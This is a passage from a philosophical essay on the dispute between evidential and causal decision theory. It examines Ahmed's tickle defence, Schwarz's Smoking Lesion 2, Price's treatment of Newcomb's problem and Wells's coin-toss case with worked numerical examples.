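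The model makes Ahmed's suggestion precise, but Schwarz's objection concerns one of its assumptions. An agent whose motives stay hidden from her while she deliberates won't learn them just by deliberating longer.

### An argument that needs less self-knowledge

Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't require the agent to know how strongly she wants to smoke. It is a reductio, which derives a contradiction from what the critic says about the case. Schwarz reconstructs it roughly as follows.

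1. Suppose that EDT recommends abstaining, and that the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining.
2. She also knows that if she abstains, it will be for this reason.
3. If she decides to abstain, she therefore learns only that she abstained because smoking was bad news.
4. This may show her that she is inclined to follow EDT, but it tells her nothing about the lesion.
5. Her choice is therefore irrelevant to whether she has the lesion, and smoking is not bad news after all. This contradicts step 1.

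Ahmed's argument is only about abstaining, but its result extends to smoking. The agent's initial credence that she has the lesion must equal the average of her credences given each act, weighted by how likely she is to perform each. So if abstaining would leave her credence unchanged, smoking would too. Price also starts from the agent's single reason for abstaining, but he concludes that she has no value for the probability she needs, whereas Ahmed concludes that her two probabilities are equal.

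Schwarz isn't sure he entirely follows the reasoning, and step 4 looks too quick. Whether someone can be moved by bad news may depend on how strongly she wants to smoke, which may depend on whether she has the lesion. If carriers usually give in, a person who abstains because of the news has learned something about her desire, and so about how likely she is to have the lesion.

### Smoking Lesion 2

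Schwarz builds a case along these lines, which he calls Smoking Lesion 2. In it, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Non-carriers have at most a weak desire. The agent is a non-carrier with a slight taste for smoking, but she doesn't know this. Schwarz wanted the gene to work by making smoking rational for carriers, so that everyone in the story could follow EDT.

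A numerical example shows that it can be. Suppose smoking is worth +200 to carriers and +1 to everyone else, cancer is worth −100 to both, and the cancer rates remain 80% for carriers and 5% for non-carriers. If all carriers smoke and all non-carriers abstain, smoking is conclusive evidence of the gene. For a carrier, EDT then values smoking at 120 and abstaining at −5, so she smokes. For a non-carrier, the values are −79 and −5, so she abstains. Everyone follows EDT, and their choices maintain the correlation. Yet the non-carrier has given up a harmless pleasure. If her credence that she has the gene is 20%, CDT recommends smoking, which it values at −19, over abstaining, which it values at −20.

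Transparency fails here because the agent doesn't know how strong her desire is. The reductio fails at its first step for the same reason. Smoking is better news than not smoking for carriers and worse news for non-carriers, and she can't tell which she is, so she doesn't know that smoking is bad news.

Schwarz is "not fully convinced" that the case is coherent, but thinks it looks all right. The probabilities are consistent, but the psychology is harder to accept, since the agent must be unable to tell a mild liking from a craving that outweighs cancer. She also can't work out what EDT recommends. To arrive at −79, she would have to enter +1 as the value of smoking, and she would then know that she is a non-carrier. Given that knowledge, EDT recommends smoking, which has a value of −4, over not smoking, which has a value of −5. The case therefore needs an agent who follows EDT without being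 able to calculate what it recommends, which is the kind of agent Schwarz had in mind when he objected to transparency.

Ahmed could call such an agent unrealistic. Schwarz disagrees, and he adds that any coherent case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice is a problem for the theory, even if the case is unrealistic.

### Ahmed's conclusion about medical cases

The book's reviewers did not discuss this dispute in any detail. Weirich lists the tickle defence among the book's topics but does not object to it. He criticises Ahmed's arguments against CDT, particularly those about sequences of choices. H. Orri Stefansson's eleven-page *Review of A. Ahmed, Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2016) cites Jeffrey, Nozick, Judea Pearl and two of Ahmed's own papers, but nothing by Eells.

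*Evidential Decision Theory* (Ahmed 2021), a short introduction to the subject, has a different emphasis. It has no chapter on medical cases or the tickle defence, and the first feature of EDT it sets out to illustrate is that EDT "recommends options that signal good news but do nothing to cause it". Ahmed finds such recommendations defensible. This doesn't withdraw the earlier argument, since he can accept good news as a reason for acting and still deny that abstaining from cigarettes provides any. But his remark that people's decision-making processes are "as subject to external influence as [their] digestive processes" fits awkwardly with chapter 4. If he is right, a lesion that altered how people reason would be unusual, but it is harder to see why it would be absurd.

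In chapter 4, Ahmed concludes only that no realistic medical case shows EDT giving plainly bad advice. Where the agent can tell what she wants, EDT and CDT both recommend smoking, so the case can't be used to choose between them. Ahmed accepts that the two theories conflict in some realistic versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting, but neither answer is obviously wrong there.

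## Where Price and Ahmed part: free choice, the past and Newcomb's problem

An argument that lets EDT recommend smoking might also make it recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The tickle defence doesn't have to have that result, because it covers only conditions that, like the lesion, work through motives the agent already knows about, and a predictor may not work that way.

In the population of 1,000, 260 people have the urge to smoke, and among them smokers carry the lesion no more often than abstainers. Suppose that last week a predictor forecast whether each of the 260 would smoke, and was right about 99% of the smokers and 99% of the abstainers. It therefore forecast smoking for 99% of the smokers but only 1% of the abstainers, although they all have the same urge. So even for someone who knows she has the urge, smoking is strong evidence that the predictor forecast smoking.

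In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice is still evidence about the prediction even if she knows her reason for making it. Someone who gives up smoking to avoid bad news has a reason that most abstainers in the survey lacked, but someone who takes one box to get the million has the same reason as most other one-boxers, and a good predictor will have allowed for it. The exception is a predictor that relies only on facts the agent knows about herself. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. In other cases, Ahmed can consistently endorse both smoking and taking one box.

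### The ultimate contingency

A more general thesis, that a deliberating agent should not treat her present act as evidence about the past, would settle both problems. It comes from Ramsey's 1929 paper *General Propositions and Causality*, where he characterises the past as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions. Ramsey called his own present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

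If the thesis is right, the agent's credence that the million is in the box is p whichever choice she makes. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so EDT recommends taking both, just as it recommends smoking. Without the thesis, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 under EDT and taking both is worth $11,000.

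In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells counts Price's 1986 paper among the attempts to reconcile EDT with taking both boxes, and cites James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) for criticism of these attempts. But Joyce accepts part of what Price needs, since he argued in a 2007 paper that an agent's beliefs about her own free decisions are evidence that those beliefs are true. He was defending CDT against Jeffrey's objection that people in Newcomb problems know too much about their own acts to be really choosing.

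In *The Direction of Causation*, Price (1992) gave the thesis a different form. He argued that people treat what they do as uncorrelated with anything apart from "what we come to call" its effects. This version doesn't mention the past, so if a person's choice is still evidence of an earlier event when she regards the choice as free, that event counts as one of its effects. Price could therefore continue to treat smoking as no evidence of the lesion while allowing that taking one box might bring it about that the million was there.

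### Lewis, chance and crystal balls

Price developed this possibility in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011; published in 2012), modelling his proposal on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to that chance. He made an exception for people with direct evidence of the outcome. For example, someone who sees in a reliable crystal ball that a fair coin will land tails should expect tails.

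Price uses a betting game to turn this exception against Lewis's own decision theory. God offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for tails. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully adds that whenever the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Going by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Going by Satan's information, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50, so on Lewis's view of evidence she should bet on tails. But if she is allowed not to bet, Satan's information is conditional on her betting. Lewis's version of CDT uses unconditional credences, which are still even, and recommends heads. Lewis knew such cases were difficult and said he had "no firm views" about them.

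The philosopher Ned Hall prefers to say that the crystal ball shows the chances to be unusual. He and Lewis disagree about what to call a chance, but both would bet on tails. Price thinks that Newcomb's problem involves the same choice of words, and he takes one box under either wording. One can say that the agent's choice affects the contents of the box, in which case CDT itself recommends one-boxing, or one can keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" and accept that CDT gives bad advice in this strange case.

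Price acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, but someone who takes one box and finds the million would apparently have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Joyce concludes that she "made an irrational choice". Price replies that if she had taken both boxes, the opaque one would have been empty. A causalist will reject that claim, and so far Price has shown only that his reading of the case is possible.

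### Sorting the cases by random choice

Price also needs a way to tell supernatural cases from ordinary ones, so he proposes imagining that a random device makes the choice. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 1,000 people smoked, about 20% of the smokers and 20% of the abstainers would carry the lesion. Abstainers would then get cancer about as often as smokers, and they would miss the pleasure of smoking, so EDT should recommend smoking. A seer who could foresee even random choices would still put the million in the box for people assigned to take one box, so EDT should recommend one-boxing there.

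A predictor that studied people's brains or habits would fail this test, because it couldn't tell how the coin would land. So Price treats more or less realistic predictors like the medical cases and takes both boxes. The same criterion leads him to disagree with Ahmed about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prisoner who chose by tossing a coin would learn nothing about his partner's choice, so Price's EDT should recommend defecting even when the two prisoners reason alike, whereas Ahmed's can recommend cooperating.

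An evidentialist who doesn't decide by tossing a coin needs a reason to use the probabilities that would hold if she did. Price argues that while she is deciding, she can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle find out before acting, because she could find it out and then do the opposite. This argument works well against a claimed perfect correlation but is less convincing for the lesion, because a carrier who learned about her lesion and then abstained would be one of the 18% of carriers who abstain. The correlation would disappear only if informed carriers abstained as often as informed non-carriers, which is close to what Price has to prove.

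He admits the test isn't foolproof. A hidden common cause might affect the random device too, or using the device might change the result. In Nozick's original story, the predictor penalises people who choose at random.

### Saying "Click!" to prevent a bill

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that causalists have no good way to insist on the ordinary meaning of "cause". They start with an example from Dummett (1954). A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. If saying it costs tuppence, this is a Newcomb problem, since the envelope's contents are already there and he could save the money by staying silent.

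The causalist says that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the envelope to be free of bills. Price and Liu ask what she means by "cause", and think her two possible answers both lead to difficulty. If she relies on a criterion that has nothing to do with rational action, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects, she must explain why a rational person should respect it even when ignoring it reliably saves him money. If she says instead that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means to an end, she has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can say whether it is a cause, and CDT can't help her decide.

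The dilemma is serious for causalists who think Newcomb's problem is easy. A causalist can still reply that causal beliefs have guided people well in every case they have met, and that nobody has met a case like Dummett's. Price and Liu would say that this explains why causation matters in normal cases, but that the dispute is about abnormal ones.

Price and Liu don't think the argument helps anyone who wants EDT to recommend abstaining. They say that people who give up smoking to lower their probability of cancer will have the gene just as often as smokers, because their reason for quitting screens off the correlation. These people therefore lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing in return. Price and Liu add that the causalist must be able to predict this without relying on disputed claims about causes.

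Here the question is whether evidentialists would in fact do better in the long run, which isn't quite what Price asked in the earlier paper. Suppose a predictor scans people's brains for a feature that most one-boxers have. Evidentialists would do better than causalists against it, which seems to favour taking one box. But the scan couldn't predict a random choice, so the earlier test favours taking both. Price's advice about a predictor that might one day exist therefore depends on which test he uses.

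### Ahmed's case against the independence thesis

Ahmed took Ramsey's phrase as the title of the last chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he rejects the thesis and discusses Price's work. Schwarz writes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that Ahmed examines several arguments for the thesis and finds none of them convincing.

The best of these concerns a gambling addict. The premise is that, while someone is deliberating, "What will I do?" is the same question as "What should I do?", so anything relevant to one is relevant to the other. The addict's many past lapses give her no reason to gamble tonight, so from her point of view they should have no bearing on whether she will. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by her record.

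Schwarz isn't sure about this reply, but he thinks the argument fails anyway. Someone who doubts her own rationality can expect to do one thing while believing that she ought to do another. He also points out that a hypothesis about the past can be evidence of what an agent will do without giving her a reason to do it. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, for example, she will probably take one box, but the forecast gives her no incentive to. He agrees with Ahmed that the independence requirement is "implausible and unmotivated".

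Ahmed also thinks the thesis can cost people money. He says in the abstract of a talk, *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective*, that distinguishing an agent's perspective from an observer's "implies dynamic inconsistency", meaning that a person's later choices undo her earlier plans. His example in the book is Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that she would press it, and pays her $1 if it forecast that she wouldn't. Afterwards she may bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

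Suppose she is 70% confident that the predictor forecast pressing, and doesn't treat her own choice as evidence about the forecast. She also expects to take the bet, because once she has acted she will trust the predictor. If she presses, she then loses $0.50 whatever the forecast was. Not pressing has an expected value of −$0.90, so she presses and accepts a certain loss. EDT recommends not pressing, since she would then expect to gain $0.50.

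Schwarz defends CDT by letting the agent's confidence change as she deliberates. As she becomes inclined not to press, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw that she wouldn't, and not pressing then looks best. This may save CDT, but someone who holds the independence thesis can't use this defence, because it treats what the agent is about to do as evidence of an earlier forecast.

### "Why ain'cha rich?" and the baseball bets

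In the book, Ahmed's main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Wells quotes him as calling this "a strong argument for one-boxing in the standard Newcomb case". Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* describes a baseball case that Frank Arntzenius used in 2008 to try to turn the argument against EDT. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

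If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox pay more. If she hears that she will lose, they cost less. EDT therefore always recommends the Red Sox, while CDT recommends the Yankees. Over 100 bets on each team, the results are as follows:

| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | 90 bets at +$1 | 10 bets at −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | 10 bets at +$2 | 90 bets at −$1 | −$0.70 |

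Ahmed and Price (2011) answered Arntzenius together in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, which appeared in *Erkenntnis* in 2012. They object that the betting example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Dummett's condition for coherently believing that an act affects the past. The condition is that the agent can't find out beforehand whether the past event happened. In the betting example, she hears in advance about a result that depends partly on which team she picks.

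Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts, because his overall average mixes people who knew different things. In his book, which reuses material from the paper, Ahmed argues that a decision rule should be judged by what the agent could foresee with the information she had. People who have heard that they will win get $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. Among those who have heard that they will lose, the Red Sox bettors also do better.

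The reply looks a lot like the one causalists give about Newcomb's problem. Among people whose opaque box is full, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people whose box is empty. One-boxers are richer on average only because more of them have a full box. Ahmed answers that the bettor knows which group she is in, whereas the person facing the boxes doesn't.

Schwarz accepts the distinction but asks why the agent's information should decide which people to compare. He says that judging acts by what she could expect given her evidence is just judging them by EDT. He would compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box, and among them two-boxers do better. Ahmed complains that nobody has given a "non-question-begging justification" for this. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed has none for his own grouping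 either. Schwarz's reply seems right, and it weakens the argument from riches for Price as well as for Ahmed.

### Wells's coin toss

Wells tries to avoid the problem with a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems a pointless thing to do. A predictor has already forecast which she will do and set a light accordingly:

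- The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast was that she would take it free.
- It is off if the box contains the bill and the forecast was that she would pay.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tossed another fair coin to set the light.

She can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she pays for the box, it is certain to contain the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes it free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill, and her average gain is about $2,667. If the light is off, she has an expected loss of about $3,667 if she pays and a certain loss of $4,000 if she takes the box free. EDT therefore recommends paying for the box whether the light is on or off, a policy that loses $2,000 on average.

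An evidentialist who foresees this pays $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Her advantage isn't due to luck, because a fair coin toss determines what is in the boxes for everyone.

An evidentialist can object that she loses only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit either, and still does better. Ahmed could correctly reply that EDT's choice has the better expected result at each step, given what the agent knows at the time, but this doesn't explain why a rational person should have to pay to avoid free information.

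The case is harder for Ahmed than for Price. If the predictor is ordinary and couldn't foresee random choices, Price's agent doesn't treat her own choice as evidence of the forecast. She looks at the light, takes the box for free and does as well as the causalist. Price has the same problem as Ahmed only if the predictor is a seer.
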